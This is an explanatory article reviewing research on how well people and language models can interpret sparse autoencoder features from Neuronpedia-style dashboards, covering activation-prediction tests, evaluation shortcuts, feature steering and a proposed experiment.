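Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts dashboards for language-model features and lets visitors search 50 million features and similar directions. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has an activation for every token. A feature's dashboard lists the texts with the highest activations and highlights the tokens on which the feature is active. Some dashboards add texts from lower activation ranges. The dashboard shows a histogram of the activation values and the feature's density, which is the proportion of tokens on which it is active. Visitors can also enter their own text and see the feature's activations on it.

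Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.003% for one feature from an autoencoder with 131,072 features. The feature's page is based on 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total. If the density refers to these texts, the feature was active on about 90 of those tokens.

The page also lists the words that the feature promotes, led by "Dashboard", "dashboard" and "dashboards". To find such words, a program multiplies the feature's direction d by the matrix U, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token:

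w = U d.

The feature most directly raises the scores of the tokens with the highest values in w. For this feature, "Dashboard" has a value of 2.17.

Promoted words describe what a feature does to the model's output, so they are only an indirect hint about when it is active, though sometimes they are the best hint available. In a 2024 blog post, the research organisation EleutherAI described a feature of the language model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. Its promoted words were "her", "she", "herself" and similar pronouns. To predict when this feature is active, a person would have to judge where the model is about to write a female pronoun, which is much harder than recognising a topic.

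### From photographs to texts

Most parts of the image experiments have a counterpart in language.

| Image experiments | Language-model features |
|---|---|
| Strongly activating reference images | Top texts with highlighted tokens |
| Weakly activating reference images | Texts on which the feature is weakly active or inactive |
| Feature visualizations | No common counterpart |
| One activation per image, averaged over positions | One activation per token |
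| Two query images from opposite ends of the ranking | New texts, some of which activate the feature |
| Covering a patch | Replacing or deleting words |

The logic of the test applies fully to language-model features, as does the problem with correlated properties. If a feature responds to the word "court" and most of its top texts are about lawsuits, a reader may conclude that it responds to legal topics. A text about a tennis court would reveal the error, but another lawsuit text containing the word would not.

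The comparison between photographs and feature visualizations matters less for language models. Dashboards already show real texts, which are the language equivalent of natural exemplars. The usual method of optimising images doesn't transfer easily to text, because it changes pixels by tiny amounts and words can't be changed that way. The finding that photographs helped people more therefore supports using real texts, but it doesn't show how well dashboards work.

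The language task is also harder because a person can take in nine photographs almost at a glance but has to read nine texts one after another and remember them while looking for a theme. More examples take more effort, and readers may settle on a theme after the first few. The highlighted tokens help by showing where to look, but a similar hint, which kept only the decisive patch of each reference image sharp, did not improve people's scores in the experiment with covered photographs.

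A feature's activation is also specific to a token in its context. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Words after a highlighted token on a dashboard can't have caused the activation, although a reader will naturally use them to work out what the text is about.

The lower end of the ranking also differs, because a sparse feature has an activation of exactly zero on almost all tokens. Millions of texts therefore tie for the lowest activation, and a random one of them gives little information about the feature.

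### One neuron, several themes

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about interpreting neurons from their top texts. BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, adds a special token to every sentence. That token's 768 activations in the last layer serve as a summary of the sentence, so each neuron has one activation per sentence, much like a channel averaged over an image.

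The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things such as a document or a business card out of a briefcase or a pocket. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have formed a clear and confident idea of what activates the neuron, but the idea would have been different for each list.

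To measure how common this is, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found. They did not know whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction in the layer, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences of a neuron (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
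| Top sentences for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four sources. They report 25 neurons, but their table divides these among the sources, so it is unclear how many neurons the annotators saw in more than one source. This makes the number of patterns less certain than the finding that top sentences usually have a theme.

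The result for random directions should worry users of dashboards more. If people find a theme as easily for an arbitrary direction as for a neuron, finding one is little evidence that the model uses the direction to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each source also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences from Quora and from Wikipedia have different themes.

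They also found signs of directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four sources as the activation rose. But these trends extend over the whole range of activations, and the top ten sentences don't reveal them.

No annotator had to predict anything, and a prediction test could have missed the problem anyway. Someone who had read neuron 221's top Quora sentences would probably have found it easy to pick out other Quora questions that strongly activate it, and then failed on Wikipedia. The image experiments have the same limitation, because the reference photographs and the query images both came from ImageNet.

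The finding concerns neurons and random directions in one older model. Features from sparse autoencoders may be more stable, but the choice of texts affects them too. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied an autoencoder with 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens of web text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features were never active, so a dashboard built from that text would have nothing to show for them. On a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active.

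### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026) come closest to the image experiments in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). They count a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, whether or not the person can describe it. Their task resembles the intrusion test for topic models. The tester sees five 32-token texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. A random guess is right one time in five.

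The four activating texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, which makes it possible to measure how well people do with weaker activations. The researchers highlight the active tokens in these texts and about as many random tokens in the intruder, which activates other features.

Human testers chose correctly in 64% of trials on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They scored 78% when the texts came from the top of the activation range. Their score was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30%, hardly better than guessing, for one in seven.

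Guessing succeeds less often here than in a choice between two images, so for a score of p the share k of trials in which testers knew the answer becomes

k = (p − 0.2) / 0.8,

which gives 55% for the average score and about 73% for the strongest activations. Online participants in the study of nine vision networks scored about 80% with photographs, which corresponds to a k of 60%. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the figures suggest that people can recognise a feature's strong activations in text roughly as well as in images.

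However, the human testers were Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the task. They saw 10 to 20 trials for a typical feature, so they could learn about it across trials, although they mixed the features to reduce this. On a smaller set of 40 features, the scores of two human testers had a correlation of 0.87. Two people who know the project well may agree for reasons that don't apply to others, so the experiment needs to be repeated with outsiders.

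The highlighting may also reveal the intruder. Suppose the highlighted words in four texts are "10 tons", "2 g", "60 mg" and "10 days", and those in the fifth are "of" and "was". A tester can reject the fifth text because its highlights make no sense, without working out that the feature responds to units of measurement. This is another form of answering by elimination. Paulo and Belrose did not measure how large this effect was here, for example by testing people without any highlighting.

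The researchers also gave the test to language models, which generally scored a little lower than people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 105 features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The researchers then adapted the program that takes the forced choice on images. Like the image program, the text version only measures resemblance. It compares numerical summaries of texts and checks whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to the rest. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores after the researchers trained it on features with good scores, and 0.42 without that training.

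In a variant of the task, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature responded to a single thing and were either on or off, strong and weak activations would occur in the same kinds of text, and people could only guess which text was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, found it in 51% of trials when one text from the lowest decile was mixed with four from the highest. Many features therefore respond to somewhat different texts at different strengths, or respond to something that comes in degrees. With the deciles swapped, the model was right in only about 13% of trials, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps weakly activating texts vary so much that one of them often looks odder than the single strongly activating one.

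### Texts that fit the theme but don't activate the feature

In the intruder task, every text that fits the theme activates the feature, because the researchers chose the texts by their activations. A reader could score perfectly and still be wrong about whether the feature is active on most new texts that fit the theme. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests this by measuring a feature's sensitivity, defined as the probability that the feature is active on texts similar to the ones that activate it.

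For each feature, they collect 15 activating texts, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and keep ten tokens on either side of the activating one. GPT-4.1-mini then reads these snippets and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini gets no description of the feature, so a poor description can't cause a low score. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

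The main test covered an autoencoder with a million features for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and excluded almost 80% of them, either because too few texts activated them or because shortened texts often didn't activate them. Most of the remaining 2,061 had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

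These 82 features are only 6% of the interpretable ones, so a reader who relies on the theme will usually predict well. For the 23 worst, a reader who predicted activation on every text that fits the theme would be wrong at least four times out of five. The dashboards would not show this, because their examples are all texts on which the feature is active.

A low sensitivity could also mean that the language model had misunderstood the feature and written unsuitable texts. To check this, people compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the 24 texts that did activate the feature as indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated.

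The raters included at least one of the researchers, but their expectations probably didn't influence the ratings much because the source of each text was hidden. The check shows that people can't see the difference between these texts, but not whether the feature fails to activate on some of them at random or because of a narrower rule that readers overlook. Its activations are equally hard to predict in either case.

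One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity encourages it to use only the algebra feature on texts about algebra. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on those texts, even though they are about mathematics. Absorption may become more common as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. Average sensitivity does fall with size, from 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The features of larger autoencoders may therefore be easier to name, but their activations may be harder to predict from the names.

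### Scoring a written explanation

Nobody can read dashboards for millions of features, so researchers have a language model read each feature's examples and write an explanation. Paulo and colleagues score the explanation with a method called detection, in which a second language model receives the explanation and some new texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. This is forward simulation with a written explanation, like the tests on image features in which a model predicts activations from captions, but here the model predicts only whether the feature is active.

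In their experiments, each explanation was based on 40 activating texts of 32 tokens and scored on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 others. The typical explanation had an accuracy of about 0.75, while explanations taken from other features scored 0.51, or chance. Explanations written by a person scored about as well as those written by the models. According to EleutherAI, one of the researchers wrote the human explanations, for 35 features, in an earlier version of the work. His scores suggest how much a careful reader can learn from the examples, but because they come from one person, we can't tell from them how much readers vary.

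Explanations based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific. Compared with explanations based on the whole range of activations, they were better at rejecting texts on which the feature was inactive but missed many weaker activations. For one feature, the model's explanation from the strongest examples mentioned only buffers that separate or protect things. With examples from the whole range, the explanation also covered cushions, zones, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

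Sampling the whole range can also obscure a clear theme, although it led to higher-scoring explanations on average. For another feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 texts. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the detection scores (rank correlation 0.59), but the raters were judging whether an explanation described a text, not predicting activations.

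Detection, like the image task, can be too easy because the texts on which the feature is inactive are random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but it will rarely fail, because few random texts contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing explanations on texts that activate similar features, which would require finer distinctions.

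A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts is also a poor guide to how often a prediction that a feature is active will be right in ordinary use. Suppose a reader recognises 90% of the texts that activate a feature and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. This reader would score 92.5% in a balanced test. But if the feature is active in one of every 1,000 texts, then among 100,000 texts the reader will correctly pick 90 and wrongly pick almost 5,000, so fewer than 2% of the chosen texts will activate the feature.

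### Right answers without the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines whether a simple rule could pass such tests while ignoring the explanation. Most of the evidence concerns fuzzing, a test related to detection in which some tokens of each text are marked and the scorer must say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

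Neuronpedia's activating examples for these features are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the middle one. That token is therefore nearly always marked in activating examples and rarely in the others. Answering "yes" whenever it is marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanations. A rule based only on the number of marked tokens reached 0.969.

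Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code, whose exact version is uncertain. If the marks on the non-activating texts were placed at random instead, the rule about the ninth token would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the models. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so the shortcut still seems real.

Simulation, an older test in which a model predicts the activation on every token, also has shortcuts. In OpenAI's published data for this test, each neuron's five most activating texts come first. A rule that predicts activity only on those five texts had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 given the explanations.

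The models may not have used the shortcut. The rule about the ninth token disagreed with the correct answer on only 16 items per scorer, and the models rarely followed the rule on those items. Chen also had a commercial model simulate 49 features, both on the stored snippets and on passages cut at random from ordinary text. It scored higher on the snippets for 44 of the features, but position may not be the only reason, because the snippets were also shorter. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The shortcuts may therefore inflate the scores, but the study doesn't show that they change which features score best.

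The texts in detection have no marks, so neither rule about marks can apply to it. But Chen found that in the current version of EleutherAI's software for these tests, the model had used 10 of the 50 activating test examples for every feature to write its explanation. Detection probably uses the same examples, which would make its scores somewhat too high.

### What nobody has tested

A search in October 2026 found no controlled study in which people read a feature's dashboard and then predicted its activations on new texts. Intruder detection comes closest, but it shows people five short texts instead of a dashboard, and the researchers themselves were the testers.

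Researchers do study how people use such displays. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool whose table lists each feature with its activation rate, a histogram, its top example and the classifier's predictions. After a tutorial, participants had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic, looking for features related to its predictions and errors. The researchers deliberately kept the task open-ended and interviewed participants afterward. Such a study can show whether people find a tool useful and how they use it, but participants never learn whether their ideas about a feature are right.

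Readers can informally test their idea of what a feature responds to by typing text into Neuronpedia. If they think it responds to units of measurement, they can enter a sentence with "three miles" in it and see whether the feature activates. Sentences that fit the idea will show that it is too broad if the feature stays inactive on some of them. To find out whether the idea is too narrow, readers also have to try sentences that don't fit it.

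### Implications for the design of dashboards

The image experiments support four recommendations, with different degrees of confidence.

A dashboard should include texts on which the feature is inactive. Weakly activating images tended to help people in the image experiments, but probably in part by letting them answer by elimination, so the support is modest. For language, the choice of inactive texts matters. Readers learn little from a random one, but if a feature is active on only one of "please stop" and "don't stop", they can see that the word "stop" alone isn't enough to activate it. Some of the texts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote for Tian and colleagues failed to activate their features and could serve as such examples, though whether they would help readers is untested.

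Showing several examples is better supported, since people did much better with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs than with one. But this compares one image with eighteen, and most dashboards already show many texts, so it doesn't help a designer choose between showing 20 and 40. When Paulo and colleagues gave a language model more examples, its explanations improved slightly and then levelled off. People may reach that point sooner because they have to read every text. The variety of examples may matter more than their number, and the results for BERT suggest taking them from more than one kind of text.

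The examples should also cover the whole range of activations. In the study of larger vision networks, people's scores fell sharply when the query images came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. This is strong evidence that the strongest examples don't teach people about the rest of the range, but the researchers never changed the reference images, so it doesn't show that weaker examples would help. There is evidence that they help language models, which wrote explanations that were better at identifying weak activations when they had seen some. A mixed sample can hide a clear theme, so it seems sensible to group the texts by activation strength. Readers can then form an idea from the strongest group and check it against the others.

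A test of a dashboard should include people who haven't seen it. This recommendation is the most secure, because without that comparison a score doesn't show how much the dashboard helped. In the image experiments, people who saw no display scored anywhere from near chance to 83%, depending on the task, and nobody can know in advance where a text task would fall. Another group could read the dashboard of a different feature, to test whether people need the right dashboard or whether any set of examples helps as much. The commercial model in Chen's study passed a similar check. On passages cut at random, its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it read the right explanations and 0.013 when it read those of other features.

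## Predicting what changing a language-model feature does

An engineer may want to switch off a feature that activates most strongly on insults to make the model more polite, or turn up another feature to make it write about a chosen subject. Researchers call such changes steering. To plan them from a dashboard, the engineer must predict how the output will change, and knowing which texts activate the feature may not be enough.

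Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations at one layer,

x′ = x + s · d,

where x stands for the activations on a token, d is the direction and s is the strength of the change. A positive s turns the feature up. If the feature currently has the strength z, setting s to −z removes it, and a smaller negative value turns it down. The later layers then process x′ instead of x.

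### Why top texts give only indirect evidence

In a sparse autoencoder, a learned encoder determines when a feature is active, and a learned decoder contains the direction that the feature adds. The texts that activate a feature most depend on the encoder, while the effect of steering depends on the decoder and on how later layers process the added direction. Training connects the encoder and decoder, because the direction has to help reconstruct the model's activations on texts where the feature is active. The top texts are therefore some evidence about the effect of steering, but readers have to infer that effect themselves.

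Predicting a feature's effect from the texts that activate it can easily go wrong. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they turned it up, the model wrote about war. The connection makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but a person who had seen only the texts that activated the feature most would probably have predicted more text about business.

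### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a feature. In each case a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the description, but it worked from different material:

- the texts that activate the feature most strongly, which is the usual method;
- the 50 words that the feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, the kind of list that dashboards also show;
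- the 20 words whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most when the researchers turned the feature up while the model processed 32 random texts.

They tested the descriptions on 9,600 features of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on 2,560 single neurons of a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The features came from each model's residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, and from its MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

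Each description had to pass two tests. In the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the sentences that should activate it.

In the output test, the researchers had the model continue three openings, such as "I think", while they turned the feature up or down, using four strengths for each opening. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. To keep the features comparable, they chose strengths at which each one changed the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount. GPT-4o mini then read the description and the three sets of twelve texts, and had to pick the set produced with the described feature. A random guess is right one time in three.

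The percentages of correct choices in the output test were as follows for four groups of features.

| Features | From top texts | From promoted words | From measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

Assuming the judge guessed whenever it couldn't determine the answer, it determined the answer in about 24% of cases for the Gemma features with descriptions from top texts, and in about 35% with descriptions from promoted words. So descriptions from top texts contained some information about the effect of changing a feature, but much less than one would want before changing a model.

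Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the output-based descriptions scored better on effects for every group in their main comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. But there is no sign of this advantage for GPT-2's residual stream, and the differences for Llama's MLP features are within the margin of error, about three points for each score.

Descriptions based on top texts were better at predicting activation. They passed the input test for 56.4% of the Llama MLP features, compared with 20.2% for descriptions based on promoted words and 25.4% for those based on measured changes. For GPT-2's MLP features, the two output-based methods passed only about 6% of the time. Scores can be this low because a sparse feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure.

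### What combining the two adds

Descriptions that combined the kinds of evidence did better in both tests. For Gemma, they scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method. For GPT-2's residual stream, descriptions based on all three sources passed the input test for 60.4% of features, compared with 44.4% for descriptions based on top texts alone. The score in the output test rose less, from 44.1% to 47.2%.

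Surprisingly, information about a feature's effects improves predictions of when it is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because longer descriptions mention more things, which gives the model that writes the sentences more chances to include a word that activates the feature. The combination worked best in the input test when GPT-4o mini saw all the raw material at once, but in the output test, writing separate descriptions and joining them worked better.

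They also read pairs of descriptions for 100 Gemma features, one based on the top texts and the other on the promoted words. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the example about business and war. For another 23%, the promoted words pointed to a broader idea than the texts did. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two probably agree less often across all features.

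The words a feature promotes can help people find text that activates it, even when its dashboard is empty. The researchers used output-based descriptions and word lists to write prompts for 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia lists as never active, and activated 576 of them. For 423 of these, one word at the start of a text was enough.

### How far to trust the output test

The test probably favours descriptions made from the words a feature promotes. The judge is told to look for texts in which the description's literal words or themes occur more often, and steering tends to produce exactly the promoted words. The two wrong sets come from random features, which usually concern unrelated subjects, so a vague description can succeed, as in the activation tests with random texts.

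Three graduate students did the output test for 100 features, using descriptions from promoted words. According to the paper, the model outperformed them, and a statistical comparison supported using it in their place. Six graduate students also rated how faithfully descriptions captured what activates 100 features and how those features affect the output. Descriptions from top texts did better on activation, those from promoted words did better on effects, and combined descriptions did best on both.

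The ratings support the main result, but promoted words had a smaller advantage for predicting effects than the researchers expected. They suspect that people struggle to notice subtle changes spread over several texts. Anyone testing dashboards with people will face this difficulty, because a participant may understand a feature correctly and still fail to recognise its effect.

### Features that promote words and features that redirect attention

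Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study what a feature "reads" and "writes" without using any texts. What it reads is the set of words that should activate it, which they find by comparing the encoder's values with the model's numerical representations of input words. What it writes is its direction in the decoder, which they turn into a list of words the feature promotes.

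Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten words are spelled alike, have similar representations in the model, and stand out clearly from the rest. On the output side, an average of 24% of the features of Gemma-2 2B and 26% of those of Gemma-2 9B qualified. These shares are rough because they depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng calibrated by inspecting features. The results suggest that for most features, the list of promoted words would not give a reader a clear prediction.

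Coherence also depends on the layer's position. In Llama-3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent promoted words, but more than half in the last layer did. The pattern was reversed on the input side. In Gemma, which uses the same word representations for input and output, coherent features were common at both ends of the model and rarer in the middle.

Liu and Deng then removed semantic features on the text that activated them most. The score of a feature's top promoted word changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparable feature without coherent words changed that score by only 0.02 to 0.13. A coherent list of promoted words therefore gives some accurate information about a feature's effect on the output.

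Other features act mainly on attention, which lets a model draw information from earlier tokens. Some change which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others change how much later tokens attend to it. At the median, removing one of these features changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparison feature. The effect on the output varies with the text because it depends on what information the model then picks up. Neither a list of the words a feature promotes nor the texts that activate it most would reveal this role.

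### How often features steer as labelled

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how well the words that activate a feature match its promoted words, and how well steering produces the promoted words. For the input score, they took the token with the highest activation in each of a feature's top texts and calculated the share of these tokens that are also among its 20 promoted words. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and calculated the increase in

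(1 − r / V) · p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked promoted word, r is its rank among all possible next words, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Few features in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the early layers, output scores were high in the late ones, and features in the middle usually scored low on both. One early feature was active on the word "primary" and also promoted it. Turning this feature up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature had an input score of zero, but it promoted "hair" and, at a suitable strength, made the model produce a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

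Top texts may still help people predict the effect of changing a feature when its input score is zero, because the score only measures whether particular tokens match and a person could notice more than that. For example, if a feature is active on the word just before "hair", the highlighted token will never be "hair", but a reader would see "hair" in every text.

About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, and excluding them improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark that pairs features with concepts and rates the steered answers from 0 to 2, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results with sparse autoencoders. Much of that gain was present before any features were excluded. Their replication scored 0.293 in one layer and 0.387 in another without selection, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's developers had reported. Selection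 raised the scores to 0.546 and 0.470. Simply asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07.

The benchmark's scores give a rough idea of how often steering a feature has the effect its label predicts. A language model gives each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested 100 features from each of 90 autoencoders and found average scores between 0.133 and 0.171 for three models. If they scored every answer separately before averaging, at most about one answer in six had no zero ratings. Some of the others will have contained the concept but been unreadable.

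Wang and colleagues also asked whether autoencoders with easily described features are better for steering. An autoencoder's detection score measures how well descriptions of its features predict their activation. The rank correlation between this score and the steering score was about 0.30 (Kendall's tau). Given two autoencoders, the one with the higher detection score would therefore also have the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

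They then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised the steering scores to between 0.289 and 0.399. The percentage improvement had no clear correlation with interpretability (−0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes for the most effective features, but the percentage improvement also depends on how well an autoencoder steered before selection. All these correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether an easily labelled feature is more likely to steer as labelled than a confusing one in the same autoencoder.

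Two papers from 2026 also caution against choosing features by their activations alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. *Look Before You Steer* preselected features that were more active on a task's prompts than on neutral ones and that had a measurable effect on the output, but between 2.7% and 46% of them, depending on the model and layer, still needed a steering strength larger than any tested.

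### Why the comparison with covered photographs is partial

In the experiment with covered photographs, displays of what activates a unit raised people's scores by only about seven points. The result may not carry over to predicting the effects of steering from dashboards, because covering a patch changes the input, while steering changes the feature.

That should make steering harder to predict, because its result also depends on the later layers. But steering may be easier to predict in other respects, because a dashboard also lists promoted words, for which the photographs had no equivalent, and an experimenter can turn a feature up until its effect is obvious. In the vision experiments, two squares on a photograph sometimes had nearly the same effect. The vision result is a good reason to test dashboards before relying on them for steering, but we can't use it to predict how well people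 would score.

### An experiment on dashboards and steering

A direct test could adapt the forced-choice task. Participants would read a feature's dashboard and then see two sets of short texts that continue the same openings. One set would be generated with that feature turned up, and the other with a different feature turned up by an amount that changes the model's output equally. Participants would choose the set they think the dashboard's feature produced. Both sets have to come from a steered model because steering often makes text repetitive or odd, and participants could otherwise spot the steered set without using the dashboard.

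The comparison feature should sometimes be random and sometimes one with similar top texts. A participant needs only a rough idea of the subject when the comparison is random, but needs to know what distinguishes the two features when they are similar.

Six groups of participants would make the scores interpretable:

- no information about the feature, which gives the baseline;
- top texts only;
- promoted words only;
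- the full dashboard;
- the dashboard of an unrelated feature;
- examples of the feature's effect on other openings.

The last group shows how well people can do when they have seen the effect itself. If they also score near 50%, the effect is too faint or too varied to recognise, so a low score from people using the dashboard wouldn't count against the dashboard.

The researchers should draw the features at random, in equal numbers from early, middle and late layers. They should include features that barely change the model's output when steered, because dashboard users don't know in advance which features those are. If the researchers measure each feature's output score beforehand, they can report results for strong and weak features separately.

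The main measure would be the difference in accuracy between the full-dashboard and baseline groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 57%, the experiment needs about 800 answers per group, or 40 people with 20 trials each. It needs more if answers from the same person or about the same feature are correlated, as they usually are. After the steering trials, participants should also predict which of two new texts activates each feature. Doing this last keeps the extra texts from helping them predict the effects of steering. The researchers could then check whether people who are better at predicting when a feature is active are also better at predicting its effect.

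Predicting the effect of removing a feature needs a separate task, because turning a feature up far beyond its normal range may affect the model differently from removing it. Participants could read a text on which the feature is active and see two next words to which the model assigns equal probability. They would then predict which word loses more probability when researchers set the feature to zero.
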